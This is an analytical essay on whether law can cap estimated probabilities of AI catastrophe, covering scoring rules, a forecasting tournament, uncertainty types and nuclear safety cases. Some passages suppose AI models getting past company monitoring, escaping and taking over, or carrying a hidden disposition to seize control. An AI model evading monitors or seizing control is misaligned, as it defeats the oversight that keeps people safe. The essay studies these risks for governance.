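A panel would make the result depend less on one official, though whoever appointed its members would also be choosing their priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Bayesian account of deference in which I treat a weather forecaster as an expert if, on learning that she gives rain a 10 percent chance, I give it a 10 percent chance too. People defer to forecasters because they have reason to trust them. A statute could require everyone to use the panel's number when deciding whether a deployment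 is legal, but that would not give the public a reason to believe the number.

A limit on the company's own credence is the weakest of these options because it rewards both optimism and ignorance. A limit on an outside assessor's credence is more defensible, provided the law specifies who the assessor is and what evidence they must see, but it is still a limit on an opinion.

### Auditors and valuers

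The law already relies on professional opinions, which makes limiting one less odd. American auditors, for example, must consider whether there is substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for roughly another year. They are judging how likely a single event is, but they don't have to give a percentage. Many loan agreements nevertheless require the borrower to deliver audited accounts without a warning of such doubt. Whether the borrower has met that requirement depends on the auditor's opinion, and anyone can check compliance by reading the audit report.

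Courts can also deal with honest disagreement between professionals. When a client in England sues a property valuer for negligence, the court asks whether the valuation fell within a reasonable margin of the correct figure. In 2010, the High Court suggested in *K/S Lincoln v CB Richard Ellis Hotels* that the margin could be as low as 5 percent either way for a standard house, usually 10 percent for a one-off property, and 15 percent or more for a property with exceptional features. A valuer whose figure falls inside the margin is normally not liable, even if another valuer would have given a different one.

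A law on AI could likewise require a signed opinion from an independent assessor that the probability of catastrophe is below the limit. The requirement would be definite, and a court could punish an assessor who lied, ignored evidence or had a financial interest in the company. The margin would be much harder to apply. A margin of 15 percent around a probability of 1 percent runs from 0.85 to 1.15 percent, while the three assessors' estimates in the pooling example differ by a factor of 10,000. A margin wide enough to count all three as reasonable would allow almost any estimate.

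Property valuers can keep their margins of error narrow because buildings are sold, and each sale price shows them how far off they were. Auditors see some companies fail every year, including some they gave no warning about. Both professions have built shared standards from thousands of such cases, and a court can hold individual members to those standards. People who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe have no comparable record to learn from, so a judge would struggle to say what a competent assessor should have concluded.

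## Can the people who supply the numbers be tested?

A regulator could score assessors on their predictions of events that happen often enough to count, although nobody can score them on AI catastrophes. If some assessors proved reliable, lawmakers might trust their estimates of catastrophe risk, even though nobody could verify the estimate for a particular company in a particular month.

The simplest measure is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events then happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days to which she gives a 30 percent chance. But Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a forecaster who just repeats the historical average for the date is calibrated automatically, although her forecasts may reveal little about any particular day.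 An assessor who gave every AI company the industry average would have the same defect, and regulators need to know which company is over the limit.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. The Brier score is a penalty of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an assessor believes that the probability is *p* but reports *f*, her expected penalty is

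*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

Her report has no effect on the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if *f* equals *p*. She therefore expects the best score if she reports exactly what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster who gives an event zero probability scores minus infinity if it happens.

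Some rules that look equally sensible reward lying. If the penalty is the distance between *f* and *o*, an assessor who believes the risk is 3 percent expects a penalty of 0.03 + 0.94*f*, which is smallest when she reports zero.

### How long it takes to find the better forecaster

Suppose one assessor says that a type of event happens once in 1,000 cases, another says once in 10,000, and the first is right. Each event favors the first assessor by 10 to 1, and each case without an event favors the second by a factor of about 1.0009. The first assessor's average advantage per case in logarithmic score is

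0.001 × ln 10 + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0014.

The unit is the nat, which measures evidence in natural logarithms. Evidence of 20 to 1 is about 3 nats, which takes about 2,100 independent cases to accumulate on average. But a record of 2,100 cases would reach 20 to 1 only if the event happened at least three times, and the chance of that is a little over one in three. There is also a 12 percent chance that the event would never happen, and the record would then favor the wrong assessor by about 7 to 1.

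Assessors can be tested in principle, because the test cases don't have to be AI catastrophes. If the higher figure is right, it would take about 230 cases to distinguish an assessor who says 2 percent from one who says 0.5 percent, which are on either side of the AI Futures Project's monthly limit. For Russell's limit, distinguishing one in 10 million from one in 100 million would take about 21 million cases.

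A law could instead ask for a forecast of a quantity, such as the number of people AI will kill next year, but that would be harder to score. Brehmer and Strokorb prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) that two such forecasts can differ as much as you like in how they treat extreme outcomes and still have almost the same expected score under a proper scoring rule. Mixing a tiny share of a much more alarming forecast into a reassuring one hardly changes the expected score, but it can completely change the forecast for the worst outcomes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens this result.

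The theorem concerns forecasts of a range of outcomes, so it does not rule out scoring forecasts on a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI will kill more than a billion people. That is a reason to write the limit as a yes-or-no question, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases needed to test the forecasters. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that judging forecasts of rare events can take large samples even when a suitable score exists.

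### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was the most elaborate attempt to get good estimates of the probability of extinction. Its 169 participants were either experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their numbers.

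Because nobody could pay a forecaster for correctly predicting extinction, the organizers rewarded participants for predicting each other's long-range forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says bonuses depended on both these predictions and persuasive explanations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same good answers.

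The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. A quarter of the experts put it at 0.25 percent or lower, and another quarter at 12 percent or higher. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially move either group towards the other. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

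The gap between the medians would not affect compliance with either proposed limit. Spread evenly over 78 years, 3 percent is about one in 2,600 a year and 0.38 percent is about one in 20,000, so both are thousands of times above Russell's limit. Both are below 0.004 percent a month, far under the AI Futures Project's limit of 1 percent. An even spread favors the companies, though, because the danger would probably be concentrated in a few months. A panel that decided compliance would have to forecast the risk in those months separately, and the tournament did not collect such forecasts.

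### Does skill on ordinary questions carry over?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. An assessor who always predicted that nothing would go wrong could therefore have had a respectable record.

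Both groups had expected slower progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 percent and the experts 8.6 percent. The experts also gave higher probabilities to the results on three AI benchmarks. Multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities for all four questions gives evidence of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but this assumes that the questions were independent. One surprise, faster progress in language models, probably explains most of all four results. An AI regulator would often have this problem when scoring assessors, because dozens of questions about the same few models may provide little more evidence than one or two.

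The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk. A regulator who trusted only the most accurate participants would therefore still have had both high and low estimates to choose from. Forecasting skill may carry over to rare events, but no catastrophe has happened that could test this.

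There is some evidence that good forecasters know more about rare events than they can put into words. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues replaced numerical forecasts about geopolitics with broader categories, like those people use when they call something "unlikely". In an email quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Mellers said that this made the forecasts less accurate, and that the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman noted that precise numbers helped especially with very rare events. Assessors should therefore give numbers, even if the numbers are rough.

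According to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. A forecaster could therefore be well calibrated between 10 and 90 percent but wrong by a factor of a thousand near zero.

The wording of the question also greatly affects the answer, so a statute would have to prescribe it. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction, the median answer was 5 percent if they had to give a percentage, and one in 15 million if they had to give a "1 in X" chance and were shown examples of rare events. In the comments under the announcement, an institute employee suggests that wording affected the tournament's participants less, because experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the employee also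 says that forecasting low probabilities has been studied very little.

### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, whose 339 members make precise forecasts about AI that events can prove wrong. In the eighth survey, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel for the first time updated a forecast from an earlier survey. The forecast dated from summer 2025 and concerned AI's effect on society by 2040. If the law capped the probability that such a panel gives to AI catastrophe, such an update could change a company's legal position because the panel had revised its view of AI in general.

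In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median expert estimates of 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. For the period to 2030, the median estimate under rapid progress is 1 percent, or about 0.02 percent a month for all companies together. The AI Futures Project's guess for unregulated development came to about 2.6 percent a month for each company. The project was estimating the chance of takeover rather than mass death, and over a different period, but these differences can hardly explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. If the panel's figures are right, the project's limit would not restrict any company.

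### The case against using these numbers in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that none of them works for forecasts of AI extinction.

Inductive estimates of probability come from counting similar past events, which raises the reference class problem of deciding which events are similar enough to count. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this problem as a matter of degree. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 percent depending on which past drivers the insurer counts, and an insurer can tolerate that. Forecasters of AI extinction have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but we can't learn from either whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

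The deductive way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a reliable model. This works for asteroids because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extend the relation between size and frequency to large ones. Data from nuclear tests also help physicists estimate how much dust would ruin global agriculture. AI risk depends on future technology and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

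That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork. They note that the tournament's upper-quartile AI expert estimate and lower-quartile superforecaster estimate differed by at least a factor of 100, and that participants' written explanations contained speculation rather than quantitative models. They argue that guesses do not meet a government's obligation to justify restricting people's freedom.

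A good track record could in principle justify trusting a guess, but Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a systematic overestimate of rare risks. They imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability, and the other does too but never goes below 1 percent. They forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. To be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would get the better score, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score.

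This goes too far, because the test Narayanan and Kapoor describe is a poor one. Only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1 percent, and luck on the other 99 hides the difference between the forecasters. A regulator could instead give both forecasters the same questions, all about rare events. If the events happen once in 1,000 cases, about 450 independent questions would give evidence of 20 to 1 against the forecaster who says 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is much harder to answer. They say that an excellent record on elections would be no reason to believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year. Success on 450 rare events in insurance or geopolitics might be just as weak a reason to trust a forecast about AI takeover.

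Molly Hickman, who co-authored the journal paper on the tournament and later worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, has defended putting numbers on unprecedented events. She argues that people who call a risk "negligible" are also making a forecast, but a vaguer one that others can interpret as they like. Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of forecast when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Numbers also let us follow how opinion responds to news. In December 2021, the Metaculus community gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure rose to 70 percent two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still writing that it would not happen.

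Hickman is right that a number is usually more useful than an adjective, and a legislature would understand AI risk less well without numbers. The Ukraine forecast, though, had a clear answer within months and could be compared with many earlier invasions. Her argument supports using probabilities to inform a decision, but a compliance quantity has to meet a higher standard, because a company can lose its business over the difference between 0.9 and 1.1 percent.

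Unreliable estimates also don't favor permission over restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on those who want to limit freedom, and say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. But if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is small, and the claim that restrictions would increase it is as hard to test as the claim that they would reduce it. Russell would put the burden on the developer instead, as medicines law puts it on the manufacturer. Who should bear the burden is a political choice. A person could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about forecasts and still want to ban the most dangerous systems, but the ban should not depend on whether an estimate exceeds 1 percent.

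### Who gains from a low estimate

Tournament participants had little to gain from giving a low number, but a company would gain a great deal from one if the law judged it by its own estimate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists the incentive to produce artificially low estimates among the arguments against risk thresholds.

A proper scoring rule could in theory remove this incentive by fining the company in proportion to its Brier penalty. But the Brier score only slightly penalizes lies about small probabilities, even when they determine whether a deployment is legal. Suppose the company believes that its monthly risk is 3 percent but reports 0.9 percent to stay under a limit of 1 percent. The lie raises its expected penalty by (0.03 − 0.009)², or about 0.00044. The maximum fine would therefore have to be more than 2,200 times the value of a month's operation to outweigh the gain from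 lying.

Even an enormous fine would fail if the catastrophe left no court to collect it. Under a Brier penalty, which is designed to reward honest forecasts, a company that believes the probability of catastrophe is *p* and reports *f* has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*². The first term is the part owed if the catastrophe happens. If nobody can collect it, only the second term matters to the company, and that term is smallest when the company reports zero risk.

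Outside assessors would have less to gain if the company could neither choose nor pay them, but they could still be biased. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI extinction are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. An assessor whose future work depended on good relations with the industry would have the opposite bias. Nobody can measure which bias is larger by comparing forecasts with outcomes, as one could for election forecasters.

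Reciprocal scoring doesn't require waiting for a catastrophe, but it rewards assessors for knowing what their colleagues think. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that future participants could start from the published medians of the last tournament. On an official panel, assessors might treat the legal limit as the obvious number to stay close to. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who best predicted the others' views gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Giving their estimates more weight would help companies comply, but these participants may only have been better at judging their fellow participants rather than the risk.

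### Testing assessors on smaller events

A regulator could still learn a lot about assessors from events that happen often. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), suggest that forecasting tournaments can track short-run events that might lead to a catastrophe. An AI regulator might ask assessors how likely a model is to get past a company's monitoring software during the next month's drills, or how likely outside testers are to find a way to steal the weights. If each such event has a 10 percent chance, about 57 independent cases would distinguish an assessor who says 10 percent from one who says 3 percent. Three companies with 20 unrelated questions each could supply that many in a month.

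These tests could identify assessors who are careless or overconfident, or who give every company the same number. They could also show whether a company's own staff consistently report lower risks than outsiders do. The law could then require assessors to pass the tests before they sign an opinion on catastrophe.

The questions would need careful wording, because events that are easy to verify are often not the ones that matter. Narayanan and Kapoor favor forecasting AI milestones, but they cite a Metaculus question as an example of what can go wrong. Forecasters put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

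Larger accidents would be more relevant, but there would be far fewer of them to score forecasts against. The median expert on the institute's panel gives a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70 percent. Because these figures are so close, we would learn almost nothing from one such event about which group forecasts better. We might learn more about how a dangerous failure develops.

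The untested part of any estimate is the step from a smaller event to a catastrophe. Suppose two assessors have excellent records of predicting escapes by AI models, and both put the chance of one next month at 10 percent. One believes an escape has a one in five chance of becoming a permanent takeover, so her estimate of catastrophe for the month is 2 percent. The other puts that chance at one in 5,000, which makes his estimate 0.002 percent. The regulator can't use their records to choose between these figures, yet the company would breach a limit of 1 percent a month under the first and comply under the second.

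## Does it matter whether the uncertainty lies in the world or in our knowledge?

A single assessor could also be unsure which of the two assessors is right about what an escape would lead to. She might be 90 percent sure that a system's rate of catastrophe is one in a million per deployment, and 10 percent sure that it is one in 100. She doesn't know which rate is right, and even if she did, she wouldn't know whether the next deployment would end in catastrophe. If the legal limit is one in 10,000, her beliefs could put the company well below it or far above it, depending on how the law combines these two uncertainties.

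Engineers call uncertainty about how a chance process will turn out *aleatory*. It remains even when they know the probabilities. As *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) explains, more data may improve an estimate of the probabilities, but the outcomes stay just as variable. Uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge is *epistemic*, and more evidence could reduce it.

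### A belief about a rate

The standard way to separate uncertainty in the world from uncertainty in our knowledge in risk analysis comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). They thought that frequentists and Bayesians were both right but were using one word for two ideas. They therefore used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, including imagined ones, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. They defined the probability scale using a lottery basket with coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means the degree of confidence that someone about to draw a coupon has that its number will be 632 or lower. The same scale applies to an event that will happen only once, such as a particular horse race.

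Kaplan and Garrick then combine the ideas into a "probability of frequency". An analyst imagines operating a plant for millions of years and asks how often a given accident would happen. The frequency is a single unknown number, so the analyst assigns probabilities to its possible values. The assessor with her 90 and 10 percent did this with only two values. The analyst must still decide what the imagined repetitions should hold fixed, but the method lets a legislator regulate the frequency and the degree of certainty about it separately.

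For a single deployment, the two uncertainties merge. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) makes this point about a coin that may or may not be fair. Anyone interested in only one toss has a single uncertainty about how it will land. Kaplan and Garrick calculate the probability for a single trial by averaging the possible frequencies, each weighted by the belief in it:

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001.

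The assessor should therefore assign a probability of about one in 1,000 to a catastrophe in the next deployment, although she thinks neither possible rate is close to that figure.

### Who draws the line

Whether an uncertainty counts as lying in the world or in our knowledge depends on the modeler, which makes the distinction harder for a legislator to use. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory otherwise. A gambler treats a coin toss as pure chance, but a physicist with a high-speed camera might treat much of the same uncertainty as ignorance about the coin's speed and spin. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the boundary a decision about "where to stop refining", and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters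 Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model.

Even a textbook example of chance involves some ignorance. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* discusses the wind on a building, which engineers treat as random. They estimate its long-term statistics from historical records, so their description of the randomness is uncertain, though it improves as the records grow.

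Software failures, which depend on the unpredictable order of a program's inputs, are another mixed case. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, call this uncertainty about the system's behavior aleatory and reserve "epistemic" for doubts about the assessment. But an engineer who could list every faulty input would need to treat much less of the uncertainty as aleatory.

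If a law limited only the aleatory part of the risk, a company could easily evade it by choosing a model that reclassifies some of that risk as epistemic. The statute would have to specify which uncertain quantities the analyst should treat as varying from one deployment to the next, and which as fixed but unknown.

### Median, mean and percentile

Once the assessor has a distribution of belief over the rate, the law must specify which feature of that distribution to compare with the limit. One option is a percentile, which is the value that the rate is at or below with a given degree of confidence. The median is the 50th percentile.

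| Statistic | The assessor's figure | Limit of one in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | one in a million | met |
| 90th percentile | one in a million | met |
| Mean | about one in 1,000 | exceeded by a factor of 10 |
| 95th percentile | one in 100 | exceeded by a factor of 100 |

The company's lawyers would argue for using the median and its opponents would argue for the 95th percentile, and both would be quoting the same assessor correctly. American rules on nuclear waste avoid this dispute by specifying which statistic to use.

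Percentiles have a serious weakness as limits on catastrophe, because they are unaffected by how high the estimates above them are. If the assessor gave the higher rate a 4 percent chance instead of 10 percent, her 95th percentile would drop to one in a million and the company would pass, even if she thought the higher rate was 100 percent. Her mean would then be 4 percent, 400 times the limit.

The mean is the better choice for a law about a single irreversible event because it is the assessor's actual probability that the event will happen. But almost all of it comes from the possibility she considers unlikely. If she halved the probability she gives that possibility, from 10 percent to 5, the mean would halve too, and no record of accidents could show which figure was right. Even if she is 90 percent sure that a system is a hundred times safer than the law requires, whether it complies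 still depends on how she describes the other 10 percent.

Kaplan and Garrick would object to any single figure. They write that one number "is not a big enough concept" to communicate risk, and that averaging the curves loses a great deal of information. Another system might have a well-established rate of one in 1,000, the same as the assessor's mean, but only a redesign would make it safer. The assessor's system is probably fine already, and the sensible response is to find out. A limit on the mean would block both systems, and the regulator couldn't tell from the mean which of them needs more research and which needs a new design.

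They also argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it. A legislature can weigh benefits when it sets the limit, but not separately for each system if all of them must meet the same number.

### A hundred deployments

The distinction matters most for the total risk over many deployments. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who misclassifies it may miss this dependence.

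If all the assessor's uncertainty were independent chance, each deployment would be a fresh draw with a probability of about one in 1,000. Over 100 deployments, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 9.5 percent.

Her uncertainty is different, because the rate is the same for every deployment and she merely doesn't know it. She has to calculate the total for each possible rate and then average:

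0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100] + 0.1 × [1 − (1 − 0.01)^100] ≈ 6.3 percent.

Over 1,000 deployments, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 63 percent if the risks were independent, but only about 10 percent if the uncertainty came from shared ignorance of the underlying rate. The second figure can hardly exceed 10 percent at that stage because there is a nine-in-ten chance that the rate is so low that even 1,000 deployments are almost certainly safe.

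The expected number of disasters in 100 deployments is about 0.1 on either calculation, but under shared ignorance disasters are less likely to happen at all and more likely to come in groups. When the disaster is extinction, the lower chance is good news. For disasters that society can survive, such as an accident that kills 50 people, the grouping is a drawback. Insurers dislike risks that many of their customers share for the same reason.

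Because the same unknown rate applies to every deployment, the assessor can also learn from experience. After 100 safe deployments, Bayes' rule reduces her belief in the higher rate from 10 percent to about 3.9 percent, and her mean estimate falls to about four in 10,000. After 240 safe deployments, the mean would be just below one in 10,000 and the company would comply. If each deployment were an independent draw with a known probability, her estimate would stay the same however many deployments were safe.

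A monthly limit, like the one proposed by the AI Futures Project, would have to use these updated figures. Multiplying the monthly chances of survival then gives the correct total chance of survival. An official who repeated the first month's figure for the next hundred months would overstate the total risk, in this example by half.

But learning from 240 deployments is risky. Before the first one, the assessor should put the chance of a catastrophe along the way at about 9 percent. If she instead had a test that safe systems always pass and that catches 91 percent of systems with the higher rate, one clean result would lower her mean as much as 240 safe deployments, without risking a catastrophe.

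### Hidden dispositions and unknown users

Engineers who assess a flood defence face both kinds of uncertainty. In the example from *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025), uncertainty about the highest future water level at a levee is aleatory, while uncertainty about the levee's capacity to withstand it is epistemic. The water level depends on weather that has not happened yet, whereas the levee already has a definite strength, even if nobody has measured it.

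As with the levee, the uncertainty about a trained AI model lies in our knowledge, because training has already settled whether its weights contain a disposition to seize control. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in was safe, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Where it is possible to inspect a model's weights directly, that is a better way to look for such a disposition than running the model many times.

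*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends modeling present AI systems as ones whose learned goals nobody can fully inspect or list. It argues that the techniques needed to read a network's internals do not yet exist and that behavioral tests would be inadequate. It treats this description as a simplification that is true enough for present decisions but needs more theoretical support before anyone relies on it for future systems.

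Uncertainty about a disposition can therefore be reduced in principle, but this is hard at present, and ordinary use will not help much. The assessor learned from 240 safe deployments because each one had a one in 100 chance of exposing the higher rate. She would learn nothing from deployments that never gave the disposition an opportunity to show itself. A regulator checking for dispositions should ask how likely a dangerous model would have been to fail the tests, and should give little weight to a long record of ordinary use.

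Misuse looks more like the water level. It depends on how many people want to cause harm, what they know and what they try, and there may be thousands of attempts. A regulator could sample a company's logs, estimate how often users obtain seriously dangerous help, and require 95 percent confidence that the rate is below some figure. More months of data would make the estimate more precise.

The rate would also change, because attackers adapt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of doubts for arguments about cyber misuse, including attackers with undisclosed AI tools, unforeseen uses, and abusers who range from insiders to unskilled but persistent amateurs. Monitoring after release can catch some of this, but Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that a developer can't be confident it will recognize new kinds of attack,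 and they suggest putting more emphasis on being able to withstand such attacks. Assessing the remaining risk requires an estimate for attacks that nobody can describe yet.

Part of the misuse risk is also fixed but unknown, since the safeguards may have a flaw that nobody has found. Measured rates are good evidence about the attacks people already make, but the regulator would still need specialists to search for such flaws.

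### When the argument itself is wrong

The assessor's two rates presumably come from some analysis, and the analysis might contain a mistake. A safety report that puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the difference with the formula

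*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*) × *P*(not *A*),

where *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound. *P*(*X*|*A*) is the probability of the catastrophe given that it is sound.

If one in 1,000 such arguments is flawed, and the chance of catastrophe when the argument is flawed is also one in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the overall probability. That probability is then about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The correction matters only when the reported figure is tiny. If the report had given 10 percent, the overall probability would still be about 10 percent.

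The true flaw rate is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model estimating that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, although they have every reason to be careful. Even well-funded physicists with a sound theory can choose a bad model. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium.

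The main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below one in 500 million per year of operation. The analysis relied on the survival of the Moon and stars despite billions of years of similar natural collisions, and reached its bound in about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far higher than the reported risk.

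The safety argument did contain an error. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because observers can exist only where their planet has survived. Their corrected bound, below one in a trillion a year, was more reassuring than the original, which shows that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The formula allows for this through *P*(*X*|not *A*), but people know less about that term than about any other.

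Physicists offered several arguments in sequence for the safety of the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva. Any black holes should evaporate. If they did not, they should still keep their electric charge, and similar black holes produced by natural collisions would then have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this approach because each argument covers some of the cases in which another fails. They still thought that the safety report should not settle the question. If the acceptable loss were 1,000 expected deaths and the chance of a serious flaw were one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and nobody had argued for such a figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one co-author of the black-hole analysis spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. A figure that small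 is almost useless as a measure of the risk, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is so much larger.

When a reported probability is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher, so a mistake is more likely to have made the estimate too low than too high. Near the middle of the scale, a mistake could just as easily go either way. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would rise to about one in ten million.

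Their method makes Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year look very demanding. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from all AI at the equivalent of one in 20,000 a year, a low figure by the standards of this debate. If that is the annual risk when a company's safety argument fails, and one argument in 1,000 fails, then failed arguments alone contribute a risk of one in 20 million a year, five times the limit. The calculation is rough, since the forecast was not about one company or about failed safety arguments. But a company can't get under the limit just by lowering the risk estimate in its safety argument.

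### The worst case

British regulators faced this kind of doubt when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could provide more of the protection. According to Bishop and colleagues, some of the reasoning seemed to be that experts were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, so one in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as the true figure.

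Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is valid. An expert claims that a system's probability of failure on each demand is at most *y*, and has a doubt *x* about the claim. If she says nothing more, the worst distribution consistent with her statement puts all the confident part of her belief exactly at *y*. It puts all the doubtful part at certain failure. Her probability that the next demand fails could then be as high as

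(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

This is Ord and colleagues' formula with the chance of disaster if the argument fails set to 1. To justify a figure of one in 1,000, the Sizewell experts would have needed to be 99.91 percent confident in one in 10,000, not just "reasonably confident".

Doubt about the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use, has to be smaller than the legal limit, however low the claimed rate is. A limit of one in 10,000 requires more than 99.99 percent confidence in the safety case. An expert who claimed a rate of one in 100,000 would need about 99.991 percent confidence to meet that limit. The assessor in the running example, who is 90 percent sure of one in a million, would get an upper bound of 10 percent if she gave no rate for the other 10 percent. Her mean was only 0.1 percent because she had put the higher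 rate at one in 100.

Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone, but it falls quickly as the system operates successfully. An expert who is 99 percent confident that the failure rate is at most one in 2,000 (0.05 percent) starts with a bound of about 1 percent. One successful demand lowers it to 0.3 percent, because it rules out a system that always fails, and 50 lower it to 0.057 percent. No number of successful demands can bring the bound below one in 2,000 unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults at all. If she is 90 percent sure that it has none, 100 successful demands lower the bound to 0.008 percent, just inside a limit of one in 10,000 (0.01 percent).

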